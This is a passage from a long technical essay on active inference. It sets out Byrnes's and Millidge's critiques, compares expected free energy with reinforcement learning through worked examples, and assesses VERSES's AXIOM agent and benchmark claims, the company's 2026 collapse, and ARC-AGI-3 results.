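Byrnes was asked whether a solid version of the result would change his mind, and he said no. He believes that the cortex is an intricate machine whose learning algorithm depends on how evolution wired it. To him, looking for that algorithm in loose neurons is like shaking a skip full of car parts to see whether the car drives. The comparison is partly fair, because the brain has thousands of types of neuron in particular arrangements. But his position is hard to test with simple cultures of neurons, because he would dismiss any result from them.

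He also argues that defenders can't use both DishBrain and the standard reply to the dark-room problem. People often enjoy being confused, and pay to watch stage magic, so brains do not simply avoid input that they can't predict. Defenders explain this by saying that surprise means departure from the organism's own model of its life. But DishBrain's Pong experiment relied on the simple meaning of surprise as unpredictability, and assumed that neurons avoid random noise because it is random.

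A defender could answer that the two meanings are the same in a dish, because cultured neurons have no body to keep warm or fed and so nothing else to be surprised about. The experiment would then be consistent with the theory, but a success in the dish would provide little evidence about animals, for which the two meanings differ.

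## The view that active inference adds little to reinforcement learning

Beren Millidge rejects much less of active inference than Byrnes does. His view, which he summed up in July 2024, is that the theory is sound in outline but so close to reinforcement learning that an engineer gains little by switching to it. He started his doctorate hoping active inference would fix some weaknesses of reinforcement learning, then co-wrote several of the papers that changed his mind.

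When Millidge started, active-inference agents could solve only small problems, such as crossing a grid of squares. He traced this to their generative models, which researchers had built as tables of probabilities. He replaced the tables with neural networks, and the agents then performed about as well as reinforcement learners that used neural networks. This left him wondering what active inference contributed.

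He concluded that the two approaches solve nearly the same inference problem and differ mainly in how they specify the goal. He also came to doubt the main advantage that advocates claim for active inference, its built-in curiosity, finding that this curiosity does not follow from Bayesian inference in the way they had said.

### Turning a reward into a preference

To compare the approaches, one first has to turn a reward into a preference distribution. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, use a Boltzmann distribution, in which an outcome's probability grows exponentially with its reward:

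p(o|C) = e^(r(o)) / Z

Here r(o) is the reward for outcome o, and Z is the sum of e^(r(o)) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If an agent gets a reward of 1.10 for an apple and 0 for an orange, then e^1.10 is about 3 and e^0 is 1, so its preference distribution gives apples a probability of 0.75 and oranges 0.25.

Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, but doubling them raises the odds of the agent preferring apples from 3:1 to 9:1, a probability of 0.9. An ordinary reward-maximiser would choose apples in both cases. The scale of the rewards therefore affects the preference distribution but not the best choice in ordinary reinforcement learning.

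Some rewards have no matching distribution. If an agent gets one point per paperclip and there is no limit on the number, Z is e + e² + e³ and so on, which is infinite. In the comments on Alexander's post, Sennesh said the two forms are interchangeable when rewards are bounded. In this example, a cap on the number of paperclips would make Z finite.

### Where the reward enters

Reinforcement-learning researchers have their own way of treating decisions as inference, called control as inference. They add a yes-or-no variable to the probability model for whether the agent acted optimally. The agent then assumes that it did and infers which actions it must have taken. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) put this method and active inference into the same notation in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*.

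The probability of "optimal" is e^(r), so rewards must be zero or less, which one can arrange by subtracting a constant. An apple now has a reward of 0 and an orange −1.10, so the probabilities of "optimal" are 1 and 1/3. If the agent starts with equal odds on choosing either fruit, Bayes' rule gives

p(apple | optimal) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75

The result is again 75%, but the reward enters the model in a different place. In control as inference, the agent keeps an unbiased model of the world and treats its success as already observed, whereas in active inference its prior already favours apples. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), describes this as the difference between encoding goals by conditioning and encoding them in priors.

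An agent that assumes it has succeeded can become reckless. For example, it might have to choose between a safe action with a reward of −1.20 and a gamble that gives 0 or −10 with equal odds. The safe action has a 30% chance of counting as optimal and the gamble about 50%, so an agent that initially considers both actions equally likely would infer, with a probability of about 62%, that it gambled. It favors the gamble, even though the gamble's average reward is −5, because it has in effect assumed that its luck would be good. Researchers prevent this by making the agent assume that it can influence events only through its actions, which lowers the probability of the gamble to about 2%.

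Active inference and control as inference differ most mathematically when the agent cannot see the state of the world directly. In that case, control as inference favours states that produce clear observations, and usually random actions too, while active inference favours observations that are likely to change the agent's beliefs. When Millidge and colleagues moved the bias towards rewarding outcomes from the prior over observations to the likelihood, the active-inference objective became exactly the one that control as inference uses when states are visible.

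Work that started from control theory reached a similar result. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent formulation of active inference from optimal control with hidden states. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls active inference a form of control as inference. It correctly adds that active inference needs no explicit reward function, though the agent's log-preferences can play the same role.

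Millidge concludes from this that researchers in either field can freely use algorithms from the other. He accepts that reinforcement-learning methods are a subset of active inference, but does not think this helps in designing better agents.

### Where the curiosity comes from

Advocates usually justify expected free energy as follows. An organism minimises free energy, so it must expect to choose actions that will keep its free energy low. It does not yet know what it will observe, so it has to minimise the free energy that it expects. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, ask why this quantity should be G. They propose a more natural candidate, which they call the free energy of the future (FEF):

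FEF = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s)]

G = E[ln q(s) − ln p̃(o,s)]

The average is over the states and observations that the agent predicts under a plan, and p̃ is a model biased towards what it prefers. The formulas differ only in their first term. FEF uses the agent's belief after it sees the observation, as ordinary variational free energy does, while G uses its belief beforehand. Subtracting one from the other gives

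FEF − G = E[ln q(s|o) − ln q(s)]

The right-hand side is the expected information gain, so G is FEF minus a reward for information. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity comes from how researchers defined G.

They also say that an agent minimising FEF would explore as little as possible, because FEF splits into a term for preferred outcomes and a penalty equal to the information gain. Whether it would depends on which parts of the biased model stay fixed. If the preferences over observations are fixed and the agent's inference is exact, FEF is the average surprise of future observations under those preferences, so the agent would neither seek nor avoid information for its own sake.

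Unlike variational free energy, G is also not generally an upper bound on surprise. In the room example, turning the heater on gives an average surprise of 0.50 under the agent's preferences. With exact inference, FEF is also 0.50, but G is only 0.35 because it subtracts 0.15 of information gain. Lowering G by seeking more information would widen this gap. G can be an upper bound if the agent's inference is inaccurate enough, but inference is supposed to reduce that inaccuracy.

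Millidge and colleagues also tried to derive G from the agent's belief before the observation. The usual steps then produce the right expression, but average it as if states and observations were unrelated. One can repair this by assuming that they are unrelated, in which case a thermometer reading carries no information about the room's temperature, or by assuming that the agent's belief is the same before and after the reading. Either assumption makes the information gain zero, and the information gain is what the derivation was supposed to explain.

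G may still be a good objective, because an agent that seeks information early on may do better later, and the gap between G and the surprise closes as the agent runs out of things to learn. But reinforcement-learning researchers already use the same argument to justify adding exploration bonuses by hand. Millidge and colleagues leave open whether a better derivation exists in continuous time, where the free-energy principle began.

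Curiosity can also come from planning, as Gershman argued. Suppose a prize worth one point is in one of two boxes, with equal odds, and peeking deducts 0.1 points. An agent that opens a box blindly expects 0.5 points. One that peeks and then chooses expects 0.9, so it has a reason to look even without a bonus for information. But an agent that has to commit to a full sequence of moves, such as "peek, then open the left box", expects only 0.4, because it cannot use what it sees.

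Researchers usually formulate active inference with fixed sequences of actions, which hides much of the practical value of information. Millidge and colleagues suspect that deriving the best way to explore would require a model that connects several time steps and includes learning. A later version, sophisticated inference, does plan recursively, using expected free energy at each step.

### Matching a preference or maximising it

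If information-seeking doesn't come from ordinary inference about the future, where does it come from? Millidge and colleagues answer this by distinguishing two objectives. An agent with an evidence objective maximises the average log-preference of its outcomes:

E_q(o)[ln p(o|C)]

An agent with a divergence objective tries to make its outcomes match the preference distribution, by minimising

KL[q(o) || p(o|C)]

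Take the agent that prefers apples to oranges 0.75 to 0.25, and let x be the probability with which it chooses an apple. The evidence objective is

x ln 0.75 + (1 − x) ln 0.25

Every increase in x raises this score by the same rate, ln 3, so the agent always chooses apples, with x = 1. The divergence is

x ln(x / 0.75) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x) / 0.25)

It falls to zero when x is 0.75 and rises on either side:

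| Chance of an apple | Average log-preference | Entropy of outcomes | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | −0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1.00 | −0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

Always choosing an apple is the best policy under the evidence objective, but under the divergence objective it costs about 0.29 nats. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.)

A reader of Alexander's post raised almost this example in 2018, saying that someone who values apples at three units and oranges at one wants only apples, not a 75/25 split. Sennesh asked in reply why a person who wants only apples would spend money on oranges. That misses the common case of someone who is willing to buy an orange when the shop has no apples but takes an apple whenever there is one. A better answer is that 0.75 here is not a measure of value but, as Sennesh said elsewhere in the thread, how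 often the agent wants to see an outcome. A designer who has only a reward function does not automatically know that frequency.

Minimising the divergence, like minimising risk in the noise-free case, rewards varied outcomes as well as preferred ones. That variety leads to information-seeking, because the entropy has two parts:

entropy of outcomes = information gain + ambiguity

The agent can learn about hidden states from some of the variety, and the rest is noise. Suppose an agent wants to see a red light half the time and a green light otherwise. One lamp changes colour at random. Another shows which of two doors is unlocked, with each door equally likely to be the unlocked one. Both lamps match the preference exactly, so the divergence is zero for both, even though the agent can learn something only from the second.

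G would distinguish the two lamps because it adds ambiguity to the divergence over observations, giving 0.69 for the random lamp and zero for the useful one. The agent therefore matches its preferences but gets no credit for noise. This is a clearer reason to use G than the argument about future free energy, but it still does not derive G from the free-energy principle.

In 2020, Millidge and colleagues had proposed replacing G with a quantity that they called, rather confusingly, the free energy of the expected future (FEEF). It measures the divergence between the future that the agent predicts and the one it prefers, including hidden states. With exact inference, it equals the divergence over observations. FEEF also reduces to ordinary variational free energy once the agent has made an observation, so one formula can cover perception and planning. In the room example, the three candidates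 give:

| | Heater on | Heater off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEF | 0.50 | 1.91 | 1.41 |
| G | 0.35 | 1.76 | 1.41 |
| FEEF | 0.03 | 1.44 | 1.41 |

All three formulas favour the heater by the same amount, because both actions are equally informative and lead to equally noisy readings. The choice of formula matters only when plans differ in how informative they are or in how noisy their observations are.

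### When the agent stops short

Like the agent that wants 100 paperclips, the apple agent with a divergence objective has no reason to maximize its preferred outcome. Millidge and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a preference distribution that has two peaks. The evidence objective concentrated almost all predicted outcomes in a narrow spike at the higher peak, while the divergence objective reproduced both peaks.

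The two objectives favor different actions only if the agent can get an observation more often than it prefers. In the room example, the agent wants "warm" readings 90% of the time but can get them at most 82% of the time, so it should turn the heater on under either objective. With a better heater and thermometer, it would aim for 100% under the evidence objective but only 90% under the divergence objective. The difference may therefore appear only once an agent becomes more capable. It also shrinks as the preference becomes more extreme, since an agent that wants apples 99.9% of the time will choose almost nothing else under either objective.

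Control as inference already includes a bonus for random actions, which also produces a 75/25 split in the simple apple example. But that split depends on how many actions lead to each outcome. Suppose one button gives an apple and three give oranges. With the same rewards as before, the bonus gives the buttons weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the agent gets an apple only half of the time. An agent that matches outcomes still gets an apple 75% of the time, however many orange buttons there are. The divergence objective is therefore the better way to state a goal that is a particular mix of outcomes.

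Millidge and colleagues think minimising a divergence might also explain probability matching. If one option pays out 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time. They then win 82% of the time, when always choosing the better option would win 90%. Minimising a divergence produces this split if a person prefers to choose the two options in those 90/10 proportions. But if the person instead prefers to win at least 90% of the time, a divergence objective would lead them to always choose the better option. The explanation therefore depends on why people would have preferences about how often they choose each option rather than how often they win.

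Millidge has since suggested ways to use the distinction in alignment, but he doubts it offers a practical advantage over adding an exploration bonus to a reinforcement learner when one is needed.

### Competing definitions of expected free energy

Later work has clarified the dispute over G without settling it. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, revised 2026) examines four formulas that the literature treats as versions of one quantity. It separates a forecast distribution, which describes what the agent expects, from a target distribution, which describes what the agent wants. This prevents the common mistake of applying Bayes' rule to terms from two different distributions.

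Two of the formulas are the familiar forms of G, which use preferences over observations and are equal to each other. The other two use preferences over hidden states. One is risk over states plus ambiguity, and the other combines the entropy of the predicted states with an average "energy". These two are also equal to each other, but can be higher than the first pair.

Champion and colleagues then ask which formula should serve as the definition. Researchers have justified starting from risk over states by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states, but only the second pair of formulas follows from that start. All four formulas can be recovered from risk over observations, with the second pair as upper bounds, but nobody has given a rigorous reason for starting there. The version with the information gain, which advocates like best, follows only from risk over observations and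 so lacks a rigorous justification.

Whether preferences are over readings or states can change what an agent does. Suppose the agent in the room prefers the room to be warm 90% of the time. Its thermometer is right 90% of the time, so the matching preference is for a "warm" reading 82% of the time. With the heater on, both versions of G are 0.33. With the heater off, G is 1.30 for preferences over readings and 2.08 for preferences over states. If the agent chooses with probabilities proportional to e^(−G), it turns the heater on 73% of the time with preferences over readings and 85% with preferences over states. Champion and colleagues leave the general question of behavioural differences open.

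Recovering all four formulas also requires the agent's preferences over states and over observations to be compatible. Champion and colleagues give an example where they are not, which can be pictured with a thermometer that is right only 60% of the time. The agent wants 80% of its readings to be "warm", but even if the room were always warm, only 60% would be. The matching preference over states would have to assign a probability of 2 to warm and −1 to cold, which is impossible.

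With the better thermometer from the room example, "warm" readings can occur between 10% and 90% of the time. An agent's preference for "warm" readings 99% of the time falls outside that range. One can still compute G for this agent, and it will turn on the heater, but no preference over states corresponds to its preference over readings. Champion and colleagues stress that this is a problem with the derivations, and that programs using either kind of preference can work well.

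Friston and others offered a different justification in 2023, starting from the physics of systems with almost no random fluctuations. There, observations reveal states almost perfectly, the ambiguity is close to zero, and all four formulas agree. They keep the ambiguity term in applications so that an agent seeks out places where its observations are clear. This is a reason to want the term, but a noise-free derivation cannot show how an agent should handle noise, and without noise G is the same as the divergence objective.

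The field has moved towards Millidge's view on one point, the distinction between variational and expected free energy. Champion and colleagues report that researchers, including Friston, now recognise the two as very different quantities, though older papers had treated one as an extension of the other. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) likewise introduces variational and expected free energy as distinct quantities with different uses.

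### Does it matter that the bonus is built in?

Defenders can accept much of this and still prefer active inference as the more general scheme. But that generality is of little use to an engineer who can add the same information term to a reinforcement learner.

The defence that means most to advocates is that curiosity comes as part of the objective, whereas reinforcement-learning researchers add it by hand. Sennesh said that free energy gives a principled way to trade exploration against reward, because it measures both in the same units. The mapping from rewards to preferences shows what this leaves undecided. Let β be the scale on which a designer converts rewards, so that p(o|C) is proportional to e^(βr). Minimising G is then the same as maximising

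average reward + (1/β) × information gain

A reinforcement learner with a hand-designed information bonus has the same objective, with 1/β as the size of the bonus. Choosing how concentrated the preferences are therefore also sets how curious the agent is. Sennesh acknowledged that the designer has to specify this concentration first. If she knows how often each outcome should occur, the preference distribution fixes the trade-off between reward and information, but if she starts with rewards, she has to choose β, and active inference does not determine its value.

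A built-in bonus can also reward useless knowledge. Suppose a coin has landed behind a curtain and nothing else depends on the result. Looking would give the agent 0.69 nats of information, so with β = 1 it would give up 0.1 in reward to look. An agent that values information only for its later use would not look. Such curiosity may still be worthwhile in a complicated world where nobody can work out in advance which facts will be useful, which is also why reinforcement-learning researchers add these bonuses.

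Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) give a more basic reply in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*. They argue that reinforcement learning assigns value to states, while free energy scores an agent's beliefs about states. Much of reinforcement learning rests on the Bellman principle, which defines a state's value by the best outcomes that can follow from it. In their view, this principle is not optimal for an agent that has to infer which state it is in. Tschantz and Buckley, who wrote the 2020 critique of G with Millidge, are among the co-authors, so Millidge's doubts did not lead all his collaborators to abandon the approach.

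But reinforcement-learning researchers can treat the agent's belief as its state. In the two-box problem, this state has a value of 0.5 when the agent doesn't know where the prize is and 1 when it does. Peeking moves the agent from the first state to the second, so it gains more than it loses by peeking. Planning over every possible belief quickly takes too much computation, so practical systems approximate it, as active-inference agents also must. Friston and colleagues are right that a method which ignores uncertainty will miss the value of information, but that objection does not apply to reinforcement learning as a whole. They also associate value-based methods with slow learning and poor generalisation, which only experiments can establish.

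Reinforcement-learning accounts usually treat punishment as negative reward, so a reward of 10 can make up for a punishment of 3. In the same paper, Friston and colleagues instead treat punishments as constraints that no reward can outweigh. Their agent rules out moves to states where it has been punished, then works backwards from its goals to find the shortest route. This might suit a designer who wants to forbid an outcome outright, although reinforcement learners can also have constraints. However, the agent has to observe a punishment before it can rule it out, which would be too late if the first mistake were fatal.

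### Active inference as constrained entropy maximisation

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) compares active inference with two other theories of why an agent might act without an external reward. Kiefer, who works at VERSES and is sympathetic to active inference, argues that agents of all three kinds keep their options open, subject to different constraints.

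One of the other theories uses empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes:

empowerment = max I(A; O)

I is the mutual information between actions A and observations O, and the maximum is over ways of choosing actions. Someone in a hall with four doors that lead reliably to four different rooms has an empowerment of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Empowerment is zero if the doors are locked, and also if each door leads to a random room, because the person can reach different rooms but can't control which one.

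Kiefer links empowerment to the information gain that remains when G contains no preferences. Kiefer also cites earlier work in which Friston and others describe empowerment as a special case of active inference where every plan is equally risky.

The remaining theory is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to follow as many different paths through actions and states as it can. Its proponents reverse the usual explanation of curiosity, arguing that agents seek food and safety because staying alive lets them keep exploring. In their models, death is a state in which nothing varies any more, so the agent avoids it.

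Kiefer objects that a real death increases disorder, because the boundary between the organism and its surroundings breaks down. An agent that wanted only to maximize entropy should therefore find death attractive. The agents in the models avoid death because their designers have already separated them from their environment and given them a set of actions to preserve. Kiefer sees this as a hidden constraint, similar to the explicit constraint in active inference that keeps an agent within its characteristic states.

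Proponents of maximum occupancy also say that an agent minimising G settles on a single plan and so acts with too little variety. Kiefer answers with a broader quantity, the generalised free energy, which includes the entropy of the agent's distribution Q over plans:

generalised free energy = E_Q[G] − H(Q)

Minimising this gives each plan a probability proportional to e^(−G), the rule that the agent in the room used. It also makes active inference more like maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, because the two calculations have the same form if −G replaces the reward. G is still distinctive in depending on what the agent expects to learn as well as on what happens to it, but a reinforcement learner with an information bonus has that feature too.

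## Whether active-inference systems perform better

Machine-learning researchers will usually adopt a method that beats the alternatives, whatever they think of the theory behind it. Neural networks spread in much this way, long before anyone could explain why they work so well. Active inference has rarely been shown to beat the alternatives. Its best results come from small games, and the company that produced most of those results has stopped doing AI research. In that company's main experiment, the agent usually scored higher when its curiosity mechanism was switched off.

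### The first deep agents

Between 2018 and 2022, several groups tried to scale up active inference by replacing its tables of probabilities with neural networks. *Deconstructing deep active inference*, by Champion, Grześ and colleagues, reviews six of these agents whose code is public. One of the agents controlled a humanoid robot, and another modelled the rubber-hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own.

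Fountas and colleagues built the most complete agent in 2020. One network turned an image into a belief about hidden states, another turned states back into images, a third predicted the effect of each action, and a fourth generated candidate actions. The agent planned with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs had made famous. It solved dSprites, a simple task that involves moving a shape around a 64-by-64 image with four actions.

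Champion and colleagues found that active-inference agents often departed from the theory. Fountas and colleagues relied on two independence assumptions without proving them. Millidge's 2020 paper described an agent that could not see the true state of the world, but in his code it could. The agent had no hidden states to learn about, so Champion and colleagues could not tell how it calculated its information gain. Millidge had found that his deep agents performed about as well as deep reinforcement learners, but if the agents could see everything, that result is weak evidence about the value of seeking information.

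Champion and colleagues then built their own agent in stages, testing each part before adding the next. They made one version that minimised expected free energy and another that maximised reward, and the two differed only in the epistemic value. They tried three ways of turning scores into actions, and only reward-maximising agents solved the dSprites task. The agent that minimised expected free energy chose "down" almost every time.

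The cause was how the agent measured information. One of its networks predicted the next state before the observation arrived, and another inferred the state afterwards. The difference between these two beliefs is what the agent has learned, so a curious agent should seek observations that make them differ. But this agent's score improved when they agreed. Repeating one action made them agree, because the agent learned to predict that action's effects and had almost nothing left to learn. "Down" was the best action to repeat because its average reward was zero, while every other action lost points.

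G includes the average of ln q(s) − ln q(s|o), the agent's log-belief before an observation minus its log-belief after, and the sign of this average depends on which belief is used to weight it. In the room example, a "warm" reading moves the belief from 50/50 to 90/10. Weighting by the belief after the reading gives −0.37, which lowers G and so favours looking at the thermometer. Weighting by the belief before the reading gives +0.51, which raises G and so discourages looking. The formula that Champion and colleagues quote from Millidge's agent uses the second weighting.

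This failure is stronger evidence against the approximation than against information-seeking in general. But Champion and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question how the term should be written for a deep agent.

### AXIOM

VERSES published its strongest result in May 2025. Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe an agent that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen without using neural networks. It assumes from the start that the world consists of objects that move in fairly simple ways and affect each other when they are close. Its model has four parts:

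1. The first groups pixels into objects by colour and position.
2. The second sorts the objects into types.
3. The third holds a library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing.
4. The fourth predicts an object's next motion and the next reward from where the object is, what is near it and what the agent does.

Each part adds a new component when none of its existing ones explains an observation well. Every 500 frames, the agent also tries to merge overlapping components of the fourth part. For example, it might lose points when the ball hits the bottom of the screen at two different places. By merging the two events, it can learn that it loses a point wherever the ball hits the bottom edge.

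To choose an action, AXIOM imagines 512 sequences of 32 moves and scores each one by

predicted reward + 0.1 × information gain

with later moves counting for less. Heins and colleagues call this expected free energy, but they set the 0.1 by hand, as a designer would with an exploration bonus. It means that a plan must offer ten nats of information to make up for one lost point.

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games that they created with the help of a language model. The games are simplified relatives of arcade classics such as Pong and Breakout, and the player gains a point for a success and loses one for a failure. They compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learners known for learning from little data. BBF learns the value of actions without a model of the world, while Google DeepMind's DreamerV3 learns a world model with neural networks. Each agent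 played each game for 10,000 steps, ten times over. Their average total rewards were:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 | 165 |
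| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 | −45 |

AXIOM beat both rivals on six games, with a very large margin on Gold and Hunt, and tied with the better rival on Aviate and Jump. Heins and colleagues say it was higher or on par in every game. That is a generous reading, because its average was below both rivals' averages on Cross and Drive.

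The result mainly concerns how fast the agents learn. When Heins and colleagues let BBF and DreamerV3 play Hunt for 100,000 steps, BBF matched the score AXIOM had reached in 10,000, but DreamerV3 still played almost at random. On Gold, both improved but levelled off at lower scores than AXIOM's.

AXIOM is also small, with at most 1.6 million parameters against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. All three ran on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Heins and colleagues report that AXIOM and BBF took about half an hour per game and DreamerV3 two and a half hours. But their figures for each step imply about an hour and a half for AXIOM over 10,000 steps, with 18 milliseconds to update the model and 534 to plan with 512 sequences.

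### Where the gain comes from

Heins and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove one component at a time to show what it contributes. Removing information gain raised the average score on eight of the ten games. Without it, AXIOM beat both rivals on nine games instead of six. Averaged over the ten games, the full agent scored 71 and the version without information gain scored 85, while BBF and DreamerV3 each scored about 2. Many of the differences between the two versions are within the variation between runs, so information gain may do little harm on most games, but it clearly isn't why AXIOM beat its rivals.

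In the game Cross, curiosity can hurt the agent's score. The agent has to cross eight lanes of traffic and loses a point for every collision. Early on, it expects to learn a lot from being hit, so it gets hit repeatedly. Merging makes this worse, because once the agent has grouped all its safe moves together, they seem familiar and the cars seem more interesting by comparison.

However, the version without information gain did better on Cross (−7 against −68) because it stopped trying to cross the road after a few collisions, so it hadn't learned the game. Heins and colleagues expect information gain to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their best evidence that information gain helps comes from Bounce, a game similar to Pong, where the average score fell from 27 to 8 without it, but even there the runs varied a lot.

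Merging made a much larger difference. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt, two games in which the player moves freely in two dimensions and can apply what it learns in one place to another. Built-in knowledge also helped. In another version, Heins and colleagues set how close two objects must be to interact instead of having the agent learn it. The average score over the ten games rose to about 94, though they had to tune the distance to suit the games.

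So the gains seem to come mostly from the object-based model and the Bayesian method of growing and merging it. Defenders can fairly say that Bayesian updating is also part of active inference, but a reinforcement learner could use the same model. The version without information gain was in effect such a learner, since it chose plans by predicted reward alone.

No ablation removed AXIOM's built-in assumption that the world contains objects. BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn this from raw pixels, and the games consist of single-coloured shapes that fit the assumption well. A fairer comparison would include a reinforcement learner that also works with objects. Heins and colleagues discuss such agents, including OC-STORM, but do not test AXIOM against them. They acknowledge that they engineered the built-in assumptions, and say that the agent would need to discover its own before it could handle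 Atari games or Minecraft.

The readable model did have a practical benefit. Halfway through training, Heins and colleagues changed the colours of everything on screen. AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new ones, and its score often dropped before recovering. Because the researchers knew which variables stood for colour, they could make the agent identify objects by shape instead, which removed the drop in games such as Explode. This didn't help in Fruits, where the fruits and the dangerous rocks have the same shape. BBF seemed unaffected by the new colours, but perhaps only because it had learned so little by then.

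### Company claims and outside checks

VERSES (2025) announced the result under a headline about beating "Google's Top AI". It said that AXIOM was up to 60% better than DreamerV3, 97% more efficient and 39 times faster to learn. DreamerV3 is a research agent for games and control tasks, so the headline was misleading. The 60% figure is also hard to interpret, because a percentage can't sensibly compare a positive score with a negative one. On Gold, for instance, AXIOM scored 190 and DreamerV3 scored −21.

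The announcement also said that a third party, Soothsayer Analytics (2025), had validated the benchmark. The firm's report covers the same ten games and is on VERSES's website. It seems to be the only outside check of AXIOM so far. According to GuruFocus' *VERSES® Digital Brain Beats Google's Top AI At “Gameworld 10k” Atari Challenge*, a summary for investors, the firm attributed AXIOM's gains to combining variational Bayesian inference with active inference. The ablations support the contribution of variational Bayesian inference much better than that of active inference. The code for AXIOM and the games is public, so another laboratory could test the agent on games that VERSES did not design.

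VERSES made other claims that are harder to assess. Its *Active Inference Research* says that its robots, without prior training, did better than others on Habitat, Meta's benchmark for household robots. Its *Research Blog* says that its Genius software outperformed the language model DeepSeek R1 at the code-breaking game Mastermind. A short conventional program can solve Mastermind, so a language model is a weak opponent.

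The AXIOM work received some independent praise from François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks. He told WIRED that it struck him as "very original" and that more people should try ideas other than large language models, according to TipRanks' *verses announces third party recognition for digital brain*. That is a good reason to fund such research, but Chollet was not reporting test results.

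### Learning a game from nothing

In a 2025 note on learning from scratch, Friston and colleagues go further than AXIOM in building a model from nothing. Their agent starts with no model and adds states and transitions only when it cannot otherwise explain an observation, whereas most machine-learning researchers start with a large network and restrict or prune it. Nine of the note's ten authors list VERSES as an affiliation.

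The agent then reduces its model by looking for loops. In a game with a ball and a paddle, hitting the ball might bring a reward and missing it a punishment. The agent keeps the transitions that lead from one hit to the next and discards those that lead to a miss. It can then play by following the loop. Friston and colleagues call this loop an "attracting set", meaning the states that a thing of this kind keeps returning to. This is a neat application of the free-energy principle to engineering, because the agent learns which states are typical of a successful player and then acts to stay in them.

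Friston and colleagues illustrate the procedure with one small arcade game. That example can show how the procedure works, but not that it learns faster than a value-based method such as Q-learning. The procedure also needs precise beliefs about a limited set of discrete states so that the agent can trace a path back from its goal, and such beliefs are much easier to form in a game with a ball and a paddle than in a kitchen.

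### What happened to VERSES

VERSES had brought together many of the people trying to make active inference work at scale, with Friston as its chief science officer. In February 2026, VERSES announced that its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, had resigned for personal reasons. The interim chief executive, David Scott, planned to focus on products for financial firms.

In April 2026, VERSES said that a large investment firm had extended its contract. VERSES had built an active-inference model of financial markets to guide how the firm divided its investments. But the new phase was to "further assess the effectiveness" of such models, so the firm still seemed to be deciding whether they worked.

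Two months later, VERSES announced it would stop all AI research and development. Scott said the company had been extremely short of cash when he took over, and that a four-month search for investors, a merger or a buyer for its assets had failed. Friston resigned, as did the president and the chief technology officer, who had disagreed with the board over unpaid wages among other things. The company also ended its relationship with the investment firm.

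The company's collapse is weak evidence about active inference, because a start-up can run out of money whether or not its science is right. The board cited the state of the products and the time needed to earn revenue, but also limited capital and market conditions. The collapse matters more for the future of the field, which has lost its best-known commercial laboratory.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, looks like an ideal test for active inference. An agent enters a turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions, and has to find out both the rules and the goal by acting. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, gives the score for each level as

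(human actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap for agents that are faster than people. An agent that takes 100 actions where a typical person takes 50 therefore gets 25%. Wasteful exploration costs a great deal, but an agent that explores too little never discovers what to do.

People can solve all of these games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% when the benchmark came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra, a newer model from OpenAI, with a human baseline on the number of actions used in each level Astra has completed. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when the systems succeeded. Brute-force methods still do, but once a frontier model figures out how a game works, it generally finishes with about as many actions as a person.

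These results weaken the argument that good exploration needs active inference, since Astra is a general-purpose model that nobody presents as an active-inference agent. They don't rule out that an active-inference agent could explore equally well with far fewer resources.

No active-inference system seems to have a verified score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize verifies scores by testing systems on hidden data. AIX Global Innovations' *ARC AGI BENCHMARK* says that its Seed IQ system solved all three games available before the launch in 536 actions, slightly more than the best human players' 528. But these games were public, the company calls the leaderboard unverified, and it is unclear how much Seed IQ is based on active inference.

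Liew's own agent, AERA, is more closely connected to active inference. Liew, an independent researcher, added a separate phase for updating beliefs, partly because of reading about active inference. AERA explores, tests its best hypothesis, and plans only when it is confident enough. Using a small, half-billion-parameter language model, it scored 21% on the 25 public games and solved four of them, while an agent that acted at random scored zero.

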